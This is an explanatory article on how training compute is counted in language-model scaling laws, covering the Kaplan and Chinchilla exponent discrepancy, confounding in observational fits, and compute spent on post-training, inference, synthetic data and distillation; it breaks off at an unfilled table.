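# Compute, data and architecture in measured scaling relationships for language models

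## What does a scaling relationship measure, and what is its compute variable?

A scaling relationship is a fitted curve that relates a language model's performance to the amount of computation used to train it. A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It computes these probabilities using its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training changes the parameters in small steps so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

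Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, usually the longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which produces a base model. Post-training is everything developers do to the base model afterwards, such as training it on sample instructions with good answers or rewarding it for correct solutions (reinforcement learning). For Olmo 3, a family of open models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training and 45 billion tokens of post-training, less than one percent as many.

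Researchers measure performance mostly by loss or by benchmark score. Loss is the model's average prediction error on text, so lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that occurred. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 percent. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test questions that the model gets right. It is closer to what users care about, but it tends to follow compute less smoothly than loss does.

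For loss, the usual scaling law has the form

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls towards that floor. The exponents are small. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a version without a floor and got an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, so that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent; the "Chinchilla" law of 2022 splits compute into parameters and tokens. Slopes differ from one experimental regime to another, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such a law as a local empirical model and not as a universal theorem.

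### Counting the compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as a multiplication or an addition. Outsiders rarely have a log of every operation in a training run, so they estimate the total from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, which developers often publish.

The estimate starts from a single layer of the network with n parameters. When a token passes forward through the layer, each parameter multiplies one input number, and the product goes into a running sum. That makes one multiplication and one addition, or 2n operations. The backward pass then works out how the loss would respond to small changes, and it has to do so for two sets of numbers. One set is the layer's inputs, because the layer before needs that result for its own calculation. The other is the parameters themselves, because the training algorithm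 uses that result to update them. Each costs another 2n operations. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, sets out this derivation, which gives 6n per token for the layer. Summed over all layers and all tokens:

C ≈ 6ND

A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. *UberWeb* (2026) lists the same figure for a Llama model of that size.

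The formula leaves out some work, chiefly part of the attention operation, in which a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) compares each token with others in its context. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that this part adds a fraction of roughly the context length divided by twelve times the model's width, the number of values it carries per token. For a width of 4,096 and a context of 4,096 tokens, that is about 8 percent. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, similarly ignores attention because it typically took less than 10 percent of the total. For the 70-billion-parameter model of the open Apertus family, also trained on 15 trillion tokens, the developers' report *Apertus* (2025) gives a more detailed count of 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about 7 percent above what 6ND yields.

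Differences in convention can be larger than that. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) list the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, again on 15 trillion tokens, at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOPs, half the figure just calculated. They don't explain why, but they appear to count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. They put a forward pass of the same model over 1.7 trillion tokens at 1.4 × 10²² FLOPs, which is one operation per parameter per token. Plotting both training figures on one chart would make two nearly identical training runs appear to differ twofold in compute.

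The European Commission also offers 6ND as an approximation for some large dense transformers, which use every parameter for every token, in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Because the EU's AI Act attaches legal duties to compute thresholds, the Commission says providers' estimates should be accurate to within 30 percent, which rules out an error of a factor of two.

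Studies use different compute variables for the horizontal axis. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. For a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of the parameters, *UberWeb* counts only the parameters active for that token. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, plot the scores of post-trained models against the pre-training FLOPs of their base models. Dozens of post-trained models can therefore have the same horizontal position but quite different scores, because the axis does not reflect anything done after pre-training.

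### Controlled runs and observational fits

The data behind a scaling relationship come from two kinds of study. In a controlled study, researchers fix the recipe, meaning every choice other than the amount of compute: the data mix, the architecture, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) and any post-training. They then train a series of models that differ only in scale. Kaplan and colleagues did this on a single web corpus, with models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers typically hold all other factors constant when they examine scaling laws.

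Within such a ladder, a difference in loss comes from scale or from chance. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) reports that loss varies by up to 4 percent between random starting points. The larger limitation is that the result is specific to one recipe. Choshen and colleagues gathered 485 models, estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from them, and found that all five constants in the fitted formula often differed dramatically between model families.

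Training a ladder up to the largest sizes is also very expensive. An observational study avoids this cost by looking up the parameters, tokens and scores of models that many developers have already released. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) did this for 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) took an approach between these two, using 77 public base models from 21 families but letting each family have its own rate of converting compute into capability. The line fitted closely within most families.

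Observational data cover the recipes and model sizes that developers actually use, but nobody held anything constant. A model with ten times the compute of an older one usually also has newer data, a revised architecture and better post-training, and its score reflects all of these differences.

### Three ways a recipe can matter

A simple model makes the problem precise. Benchmark scores cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a straight line in compute would sooner or later leave the possible range. Researchers therefore convert a score s into log-odds, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), which has no bounds, and fit the line there:

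logit(score) = a + b · log₁₀(C) + g · q + error

Here a is a baseline, b is the gain in log-odds from ten times the compute, q is the quality of the recipe, and g measures how strongly q affects the score. Combining data, architecture and post-training into one number is crude, and nobody observes q directly. Mertens and colleagues use a model's release period and developer as proxies for it. With those in the equation, they estimate b at 0.79 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A gain of that size raises a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent, but from 90 percent only to about 95 percent.

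The recipe can shift the curve without changing its slope. For example, better filtering of the corpus might raise the curve by adding the same amount of log-odds at every level of compute. If recipes vary in this way and independently of compute, an analyst who ignores q will still estimate b correctly on average, but the points will scatter more widely around the line.

The recipe can also change the slope, so that each additional unit of compute improves performance more under one recipe than under another. This adds a term, h · q · log₁₀(C), to the equation and makes the slope b + hq. A single line fitted to many recipes then has a blended slope that may not hold for any of them. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) call this effect modification in their glossary for epidemiologists, *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, and point out that its presence depends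 on the scale of measurement. Here too, two curves that are parallel in log-odds are not parallel in percentage points, as the steps from 50 and from 90 percent show. A claim that one architecture "scales better" than another therefore needs to state the units.

The remaining possibility is that recipe quality goes together with compute. Suppose that, across released models, q = k + d · log₁₀(C) plus noise, so that d measures how much better recipes get as budgets grow tenfold. An analyst who leaves q out is then fitting

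logit(score) = (a + gk) + (b + gd) · log₁₀(C) + error

and the measured slope is b + gd. With invented numbers: if ten times the compute is really worth 0.6 and the better recipes that come with it add 0.2, the fit returns 0.8 and credits all of it to compute. The bias can run the other way. Where developers put their best data and methods into small models, d is negative and the fit understates what compute does.

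Only this last case is confounding in the strict sense. Igelström and colleagues define confounding as a bias that can arise when a cause under study and its outcome share an uncontrolled common cause. Calendar time is an obvious candidate for the common cause, since later models have both more compute and better recipes. A developer's wealth is another. But if a developer has to change the recipe because the budget is large, for example by adding worse text after running out of good text, then the recipe is a mediator, meaning that it lies on the path from compute to score. Whether to remove its influence depends on whether one wants the whole effect of a larger budget or only the part that does not pass through the data.

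A controlled study does not have this bias, because q is the same in every run and is absorbed into the baseline. But the slope b it measures is specific to its own recipe, and other recipes may have different slopes.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains from a better recipe are measured in awkward units, such as points on one test or hundredths of a unit of loss. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert these gains into compute. They measure how well a model with the improvement performs at compute C, then estimate the compute C′ that a model without it would need to perform equally well. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain, so an improvement that helps as much as five times the compute has a gain of 5.

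In the simple model with slope b, a shift of size s in log-odds has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(s/b). Because the slope is in the exponent, an error in estimating it affects every gain computed from it. If b is 0.6, a shift of 0.3 is equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.2, but if confounding has raised the estimate of b to 0.8, the computed factor is only 2.4.

The gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the post-training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback, was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the compute at following instructions and more than 130 times on some other language benchmarks, but gave no gain on many more. When two recipes' curves have different slopes, the gain also varies with the amount of compute, so a single number can't describe it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson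 and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function f(C), where the new recipe needs only C/f(C) to match what the old one achieves with C. For example, if an old recipe with a slope of 0.6 and a new one with a slope of 0.8 perform equally at 10²¹ FLOPs, the gain by Davidson and colleagues' ratio is a factor of about 2 at 10²² FLOPs and 10 at 10²⁴.

### What is attainable, and why

These data can also be used to ask what performance is attainable at a given amount of compute, which is how Zhang and colleagues frame the question for a developer with a fixed pre-training budget. They answer it with a capability frontier, a curve through the 98th percentile of observed scores at each level of compute, and add that this "does not claim compute is the only driver". The combined slope b + gd may be the right one for this purpose, because a developer that uses ten times as much compute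 for its next model will probably improve its recipe as well, provided that recipes keep improving as budgets grow, as they did before.

Explaining why models at a given level of compute perform as they do requires separate values for b and g. In the example with invented numbers, a developer that buys ten times the compute and keeps the same recipe should expect a gain of 0.6, not 0.8. A developer that cannot get more compute needs to know how much a better recipe alone would improve performance. A fit with compute as its only input cannot provide either number, because every combination of b, g and d with the same total b + gd produces the same line.

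## How much does a fitted exponent depend on how compute is counted?

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more, because C ≈ 6ND fixes the product of parameters N and tokens D. Researchers describe the best choice with a power law,

N_opt ∝ C^p

where N_opt is the model size that reaches the lowest loss at compute C. If p is 0.5, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate as budgets rise. If p is higher, most of the extra compute should go into a bigger model. The two best-known studies of this question disagreed about p, and a large part of the disagreement came from which parameters they counted.

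### From 0.73 to 0.50

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues estimated p, the exponent relating optimal model size to compute, at 0.73. With ten times the compute, the optimal model would then be about 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Developers acted on this result when they scaled up their models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

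Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated p in three ways. They first took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute, which gave 0.50. They then fixed nine budgets, trained models of several sizes at each, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best size. This is the IsoFLOP method, and it gave 0.49. Finally they fitted a formula to all the losses at once, the "Chinchilla" law:

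L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^x + B/D^y

Minimising this loss at fixed compute gives p = y/(x + y), which came to 0.46.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compared its scaling law with the older one from "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" at 10²¹ FLOPs. The older law gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the new one gave 2.86 billion. Of two models trained at close to those sizes, the smaller finished with the lower loss. Chinchilla, which followed the new allocation with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, then beat Gopher at about the same compute.

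None of this explained why the first estimate was so high. Hoffmann and colleagues offered a plausible explanation, the learning rate schedule, but two studies published in 2024 found that it accounts for little of the gap. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on one long schedule for every model. A loss read partway through such a schedule is higher than the final loss of a run whose schedule ends at that point, so short runs look worse than they would with schedules of their own length.

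### Leaving out the embeddings

Kaplan and colleagues excluded embedding parameters because models with different numbers of layers then fell on a single curve rather than on separate ones. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) worked out how this choice affects p when the models are small.

They began by relating the two counts. Let N_T be the total number of parameters and N_n the number without embeddings. If a transformer keeps the same proportions as it grows, its number of layers rises with its width, and each layer's parameters rise with the square of the width. N_n therefore grows as the cube of the width. The embedding table holds one row per vocabulary entry, so it grows only in proportion to the width, which is to say as the cube root of N_n:

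N_T = N_n + ω · N_n^(1/3)

The value of ω fitted to the Chinchilla model sizes is about 47,500. With this value, embeddings make up about 83 percent of the parameters in a model with one million non-embedding parameters, half in a model with ten million, and less than 5 percent in a model with one billion.

Next they substituted this expression for N in the Chinchilla law, replaced total compute with non-embedding compute, 6·N_n·D, and solved for the best N_n. The result is no longer a power law, because its slope on logarithmic axes changes with scale. To see why, suppose the best policy is to double total parameters and tokens together. In a large model, doubling total parameters also doubles N_n, so compute rises fourfold while N_n rises twofold, and the exponent is 0.5. In a very small model, nearly all parameters are embeddings, so doubling the total means doubling the width, which raises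 N_n eightfold. Non-embedding compute then rises 8 × 2 = 16-fold, so the same policy gives an exponent of 0.75, since 16^0.75 = 8.

With fitted constants, the local exponent is about 0.76 for the smallest models, rises to about 0.98 near two million non-embedding parameters, and falls to 0.54 by one billion.

Finally, Pearce and Song imitated the 2020 study. They generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla law for 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted a single power law to the best points. The fitted exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants and 0.78 with those from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), the research group Epoch AI's re-analysis of the same experiments. Both are close to the 2020 study's 0.73.

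This derivation assumes that the Chinchilla law holds for models with fewer than a thousand parameters, but the smallest model used to fit the law had about 44 million. Pearce and Song's training runs give the derivation some support at small scale. They trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got p = 0.49 with total parameters and 0.74 without embeddings. If Hoffmann and colleagues were right, giving each token budget its own learning-rate schedule should have lowered the exponent, but the exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.49. However, these models had a context length of only 16 tokens.

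### Warm-up and tuning

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, studied the same puzzle with over 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured directly, rather than the 0.73 obtained after correcting for training batch size. They first reproduced this uncorrected result on two sets of web text, then changed one thing at a time.

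| Set-up | p on OpenWebText2 | p on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the network's final numbers into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. This takes a full matrix multiplication, whereas the input embedding only requires looking up a row in a table. Leaving the output layer out of the count understates compute by roughly 10 percent for the larger models and 90 percent for the smallest.

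Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, that is more text than the best model should see in its whole training, so small models needed extra tokens to get through it. This made the best models at low compute too small, so the best model size appeared to grow too fast with compute. The fixed batch of about half a million tokens had a related effect, because it left the best small models only a few hundred steps.

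The two explanations involve nearly identical corrections to the parameter count. Pearce and Song add back an embedding table with one row per vocabulary entry, and Porian and colleagues add back an output layer of the same size. Both find that counting all or nearly all parameters and tuning learning rates bring p to about 0.5, and that learning-rate decay is not the main cause.

Pearce and Song differ from Porian and colleagues on how much of the gap is left for other causes to explain. In the table, counting the output layer accounts for 0.13 to 0.17 of a total fall of about 0.34, which is less than half. Pearce and Song can explain almost the whole gap by the count alone because they start from an exponent of 0.73 and simulate much smaller models, where embeddings make up a larger share of the parameters. They did not identify the warm-up problem. Porian and colleagues' experiments are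 the better evidence because they used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's and changed the training set-up directly.

A close fit does not rule out these problems. In Porian and colleagues' runs, the straight line fitted to the best model sizes had an R² (the share of variation it explains) of at least 0.998 with the uncorrected set-up and at least 0.997 with the tuned one. Over a limited range, a curve whose slope changes slowly looks like a power law.

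### Which counting differences matter

Multiplying every compute count by the same factor shifts a line on logarithmic axes sideways without changing its slope. Conventions for counting operations that differ by a factor of two therefore give the same exponent within one study. The exponent changes when a count omits part of the compute and that part's share of the total varies with scale, as the share from embeddings does.

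Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, refitted the Chinchilla data with different parameter counts. The published counts can be read in three ways that differ by up to 15 percent, and all three gave much the same law and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Multiplying all counts by a constant also changed x, the exponent on model size, very little, but adding or subtracting a constant of up to 40 million parameters moved x between 0.20 and 0.48. Subtraction, which resembles leaving out embeddings, lowers x and so raises p = y/(x + y), where y is the exponent on data and p is the exponent relating the best model size to compute.

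The exponent that links loss to compute also depends on how compute is counted. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the same training runs with three formulas for compute and gets exponents from 0.065 to 0.074. Ten times the compute removes 14 percent of the loss above the floor at the lowest exponent and 16 percent at the highest. Including embeddings gives the steepest curve because it adds proportionally more compute to the small models, which narrows the range of compute over which the loss falls.

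Whether the fitted formula includes a floor also contributes to the larger disagreement over this exponent. Pearce and Song compare 0.057 from the 2020 study, whose formula has no floor, with 0.155 to 0.178 from Chinchilla, whose formula has one. When they analyzed the Chinchilla curves under the 2020 study's conditions, with small models, non-embedding compute and no floor, they got 0.066 to 0.069.

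Some researchers recommend counting total parameters in future work, but practice remains divided. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that non-embedding parameters give the cleanest fit and extrapolation. For mixture-of-experts models, researchers must also choose between counting active and total parameters.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, play down the importance of the counting method. They counted parameters in six ways for models of 4 to 34 million parameters and got a reasonable scaling law each time. They found that tuning mattered far more. They saw no law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each scale, and got an accurate one only with 256. This result fits with Porian and colleagues' last correction and is a good reason to distrust exponents from small models that nobody tuned carefully. It does not settle the question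 of counting, though, because Lourie and colleagues judge a law by how well it describes and predicts loss, and laws fitted with different counts can do that equally well while having different exponents.

### One set of runs, three exponents

*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, October 2026) shows this dependence in a single set of runs. Spiking networks have units that pass on only ones and zeros, so special hardware can run them with little energy. The paper's models build on RWKV, a recurrent architecture that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. Saunders and colleagues trained 19 models at four budgets from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, all on one corpus of educational web pages, and applied the IsoFLOP method.

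The models have separate vocabulary tables at the input and the output, which together hold 67 percent of the parameters in the smallest model and 15 percent in the largest. The fitted exponent p is 0.748 when neither table is counted, 0.624 when only the output table is counted, and 0.556 when both are. R² is about 0.996 in all three cases. The same data can therefore support an exponent close to Kaplan's or fairly close to Chinchilla's.

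Saunders and colleagues prefer the total count and conclude that the apparent departure from 0.5 is largely an artefact of counting. Their conclusion depends on including the input table, which involves almost no arithmetic. Pearce and Song's total includes one vocabulary table, not two, so its nearest equivalent here is the middle count, which gives p = 0.624. The three fits also use the same four budget figures, taken from the middle count, whereas Pearce and Song recalculated compute along with parameters. The 0.748 is therefore not an exact counterpart of the 2020 exponent.

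The absolute values are uncertain as well. Dropping one budget at a time moves the total-count exponent between 0.532 and 0.615, and fitting only two or three budgets gives 0.454 or 0.537. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the IsoFLOP method becomes inaccurate when the sampled sizes drift away from the optimum as compute grows. That drift occurs in these runs, where the midpoint of the sampled sizes is about 10 percent above the fitted optimum at the smallest budget and 45 percent below it at the largest. The difference between conventions is much steadier. The middle count gives an exponent 0.06 to 0.07 higher than the total count, whichever budget one drops.

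Fits that agree on p can still imply different optimal models. The total count gives an optimum of 3.5 to 5.5 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla.

Saunders and colleagues trained ordinary RWKV models and transformers on the same data at the same budgets, tuning the learning rate for each architecture. They report the lowest loss at each budget in nats, the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms.

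| Compute (FLOPs) | Transformer | RWKV | Spiking RWKV | RWKV minus transformer | Spiking minus RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 0.168 | 0.338 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 | 0.166 | 0.305 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 | 0.151 | 0.266 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 | 0.164 | 0.225 |

The gap between RWKV and the transformer stays at about 0.16 nats, which means the transformer typically gives the right token a probability about 17 percent higher. In the simple model above, RWKV shifts the curve without changing its slope. The loss added by spiking falls from 0.34 to 0.23 nats, so spiking both shifts the curve and changes its slope.

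The extra loss from spiking may not fall steadily as compute grows. The paper's full list of runs includes spiking models with losses of 3.441 and 3.256 at the two middle budgets, about 0.04 below the values in the comparison. With those losses, the gap to the baselines would be 0.338, 0.264, 0.226 and 0.226 across the four budgets, and nearly all of the fall would come before 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Each baseline configuration also has only one run.

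Differences in p that researchers attribute to data or architecture are often smaller than the 0.19 range that results here from counting compute in different ways. Czech and colleagues list published exponents from many studies, including DeepSeek's 0.450, 0.524 and 0.578 for three different text corpora. Such a spread can be evidence about the effect of data within one study that counts compute consistently, but it may be no evidence at all when the exponents come from studies that count differently.

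### Extrapolating the exponents

Small differences in p produce large differences in predicted model size when a developer plans far beyond the measured range. From 10¹⁹ to 10²⁴ FLOPs, compute grows by a factor of 10⁵. With p = 0.748 the optimal size grows by 10^(5 × 0.748), or about 5,500-fold, and with p = 0.556 it grows by about 600-fold. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the spiking study's optimum is roughly 600 million parameters without the vocabulary tables and 693 million with them. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the two fits therefore predict optimal sizes of about 3.3 trillion and 0.42 trillion parameters, respectively.

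The two lines cannot both be right, because they differ nearly eightfold at a scale where the two counts are almost equal and must therefore give almost the same optimum. If a model of 420 billion parameters kept the proportions of the largest one in the study, its two vocabulary tables would hold about 1.2 billion parameters, or 0.3 percent of the total. In a larger model the share would be smaller still.

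Pearce and Song's derivation indicates that the non-embedding exponent is high only while embeddings are a substantial but shrinking part of the model, and that it falls towards the total-parameter exponent as they become negligible. The total-parameter exponent, 0.556, is therefore safer for extrapolation, but it is still a rough guide. Leaving out one compute budget at a time gives exponents from 0.532 to 0.615, which imply growth of about 460-fold to 1,200-fold over the same five orders of magnitude.

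## What computation does a pre-training count leave out?

The formula C ≈ 6ND covers one pre-training run of one model on a fixed body of text. Two models with the same number of parameters N and pre-training tokens D get the same count, even if one developer used far more computation to reach its model's scores. The extra computation may come after pre-training, in further training or in generating longer answers. It may also come earlier, when another model writes or annotates the training text.

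### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

The pre-training count 6ND leaves out reinforcement learning, because D counts only pre-training tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a checker rewards the correct ones, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Writing each token takes a forward pass of about 2N operations and learning from it takes another 6N, for a total of roughly 8N.

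For years, leaving out post-training compute made little difference to the total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Developers then began to scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75 percent of its pre-training compute.

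A pre-training count leaves out post-training, which used more compute than pre-training in at least one model, Composer 1.5 from the programming-tools company Cursor. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Cursor ran reinforcement learning 20 times further than it had for Composer 1, on the same pre-trained model. The two versions therefore have identical pre-training counts, but Composer 1.5 scores higher on Cursor's internal coding benchmark. Cursor gives no FLOP figures for either stage.

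Khatri and colleagues measured how scores rise with reinforcement-learning compute, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

P(C) = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (C_half/C)^k)

C is reinforcement-learning compute alone, P₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, P_max is the ceiling, C_half is the compute needed for half of the gain, and k sets the steepness. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision. Three repeated runs of their final recipe suggest a margin of error of about 0.02. So two models can match in both pre-training and reinforcement-learning compute and still level off at different scores. But removing the higher precision from the final recipe reduced the same model's performance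 only slightly, so the ceiling depends on how the training choices combine. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the returns also depend on how the base model and the training problems interact.

Varying pre-training and reinforcement learning together would cost too much with large language models, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with 36 combinations of the two stages. Models with a lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games also improved faster. From a scaling law fitted to these results, Shen and colleagues calculate that the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rises from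 about 20 percent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 percent for a 680-million-parameter one. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same link between pre-training and later gains, but that experiment did not test how to divide compute between the two stages.

If developers follow such a rule, post-training compute grows faster than pre-training compute. The slope of a fit on pre-training FLOPs alone then combines the effects of pre-training and post-training compute. This is the confounded slope b + gd from the simple model above.

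### Computation spent on answers

Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so once a model has generated three times as many tokens for its users as it was pre-trained on, generation has used about as much compute as pre-training. For a benchmark score, the relevant quantity is compute per question. The same model can get different scores depending on how long the tester lets it reason.

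In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg estimated the combined effect of reasoning training and longer answers. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to score for OpenAI's GPT models. They then found the pre-training compute at which the curve reaches the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, which they considered o1's likely predecessor. This ratio, the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Other tests and a pair of Claude models gave values between 1 and 100, centred on about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the training compute.

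The Claude pair allows a rough division of the gain, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain to training and half to longer answers. Since gains multiply, splitting a tenfold gain evenly gives a factor of about three for each. Extended thinking made the answers 10 to 20 times as long. But even without it, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so some of the gain attributed to training came from using more compute to answer.

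The tenfold figure is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. It is based on only a few models and assumes that each pair shares a base model, which the developers had not confirmed. The fitted curve also mixes the effect of compute with other improvements in the GPT series, which would make the curve too steep and the estimated gain too small. The gain also varies by task, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

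There is even less evidence on how answering compute trades off against reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses a comparison that the Oxford researcher Toby Ord drew from OpenAI's charts for o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, 100 times as much answering compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the slopes come from only a few points.

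An analyst also can't simply add answer length to the scaling equation, because newer models can reach the same score with fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score.

### Synthetic training data

Many developers have one language model rewrite web pages, for instance as tutorials or tables, and then train another model on the results. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, charge this work to the new model's budget. If the rewriter has N_r parameters and rewrites make up a fraction R of the training tokens, then

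C_total = 6ND + 4·N_r·R·D

because the rewriter spends about 2N_r operations on each token it reads and another 2N_r on each token it writes. The second term is 2N_r·R/(3N) times the first. With R at 0.32, rewriting adds 21 percent to the compute when the two models are equally large, but only 2 percent when the new model is ten times the size of the rewriter. Omitting it therefore changes the slope of a fitted line as well as its position, just as omitting embeddings does.

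Roberts and colleagues trained models with eleven values of R at small budgets and used them to predict the best value at larger ones. The best value rises from under 10 percent at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 32 percent at 10²² FLOPs. They then trained four models at 10²² FLOPs with the same size and number of tokens, and hence the same 6ND. On a varied collection of texts, the model trained with 32 percent rewrites had a loss of 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for the model trained only on natural text.

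Their formula still omits the training of the rewriter, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs to train. The rewriter's loss was 0.972, only slightly better than the new model's, so the new model looks about 11 times as efficient if only its own FLOPs are counted. If all of the rewriter's training is included, the total is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs and the advantage disappears. Neither comparison isolates the value of rewriting, because the rewriter was easy to match with less compute, since its developers had trained it on about 6,500 tokens per parameter, far beyond the compute-optimal 20 or so.

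*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) includes the compute used to train its text generator in the total. Producing the data took 26.7 percent of total compute for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2 percent for one with 1.1 billion.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. These carry more information than the single token that actually came next. *Distillation Scaling Laws* gives a cost formula with three parts, which in simplified form is

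C_total = 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + s·6·N_T·D_T

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The first term is the student's training, and the second is the teacher's forward passes over the student's text. The third is the share s of the teacher's own training that the analyst charges to this student. If ten students divide the cost of a teacher equally, s is 0.1. A standard pre-training count stops after the first term.

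The numbers in this example are invented. A student model with 2 billion parameters learns from 400 billion tokens, and its teacher, with 20 billion parameters, learned from 4 trillion. A model trained without a teacher would need 3 × 10²² FLOPs to do as well as the student. The last column divides this figure by each count.

| What the count includes | FLOPs | Apparent compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
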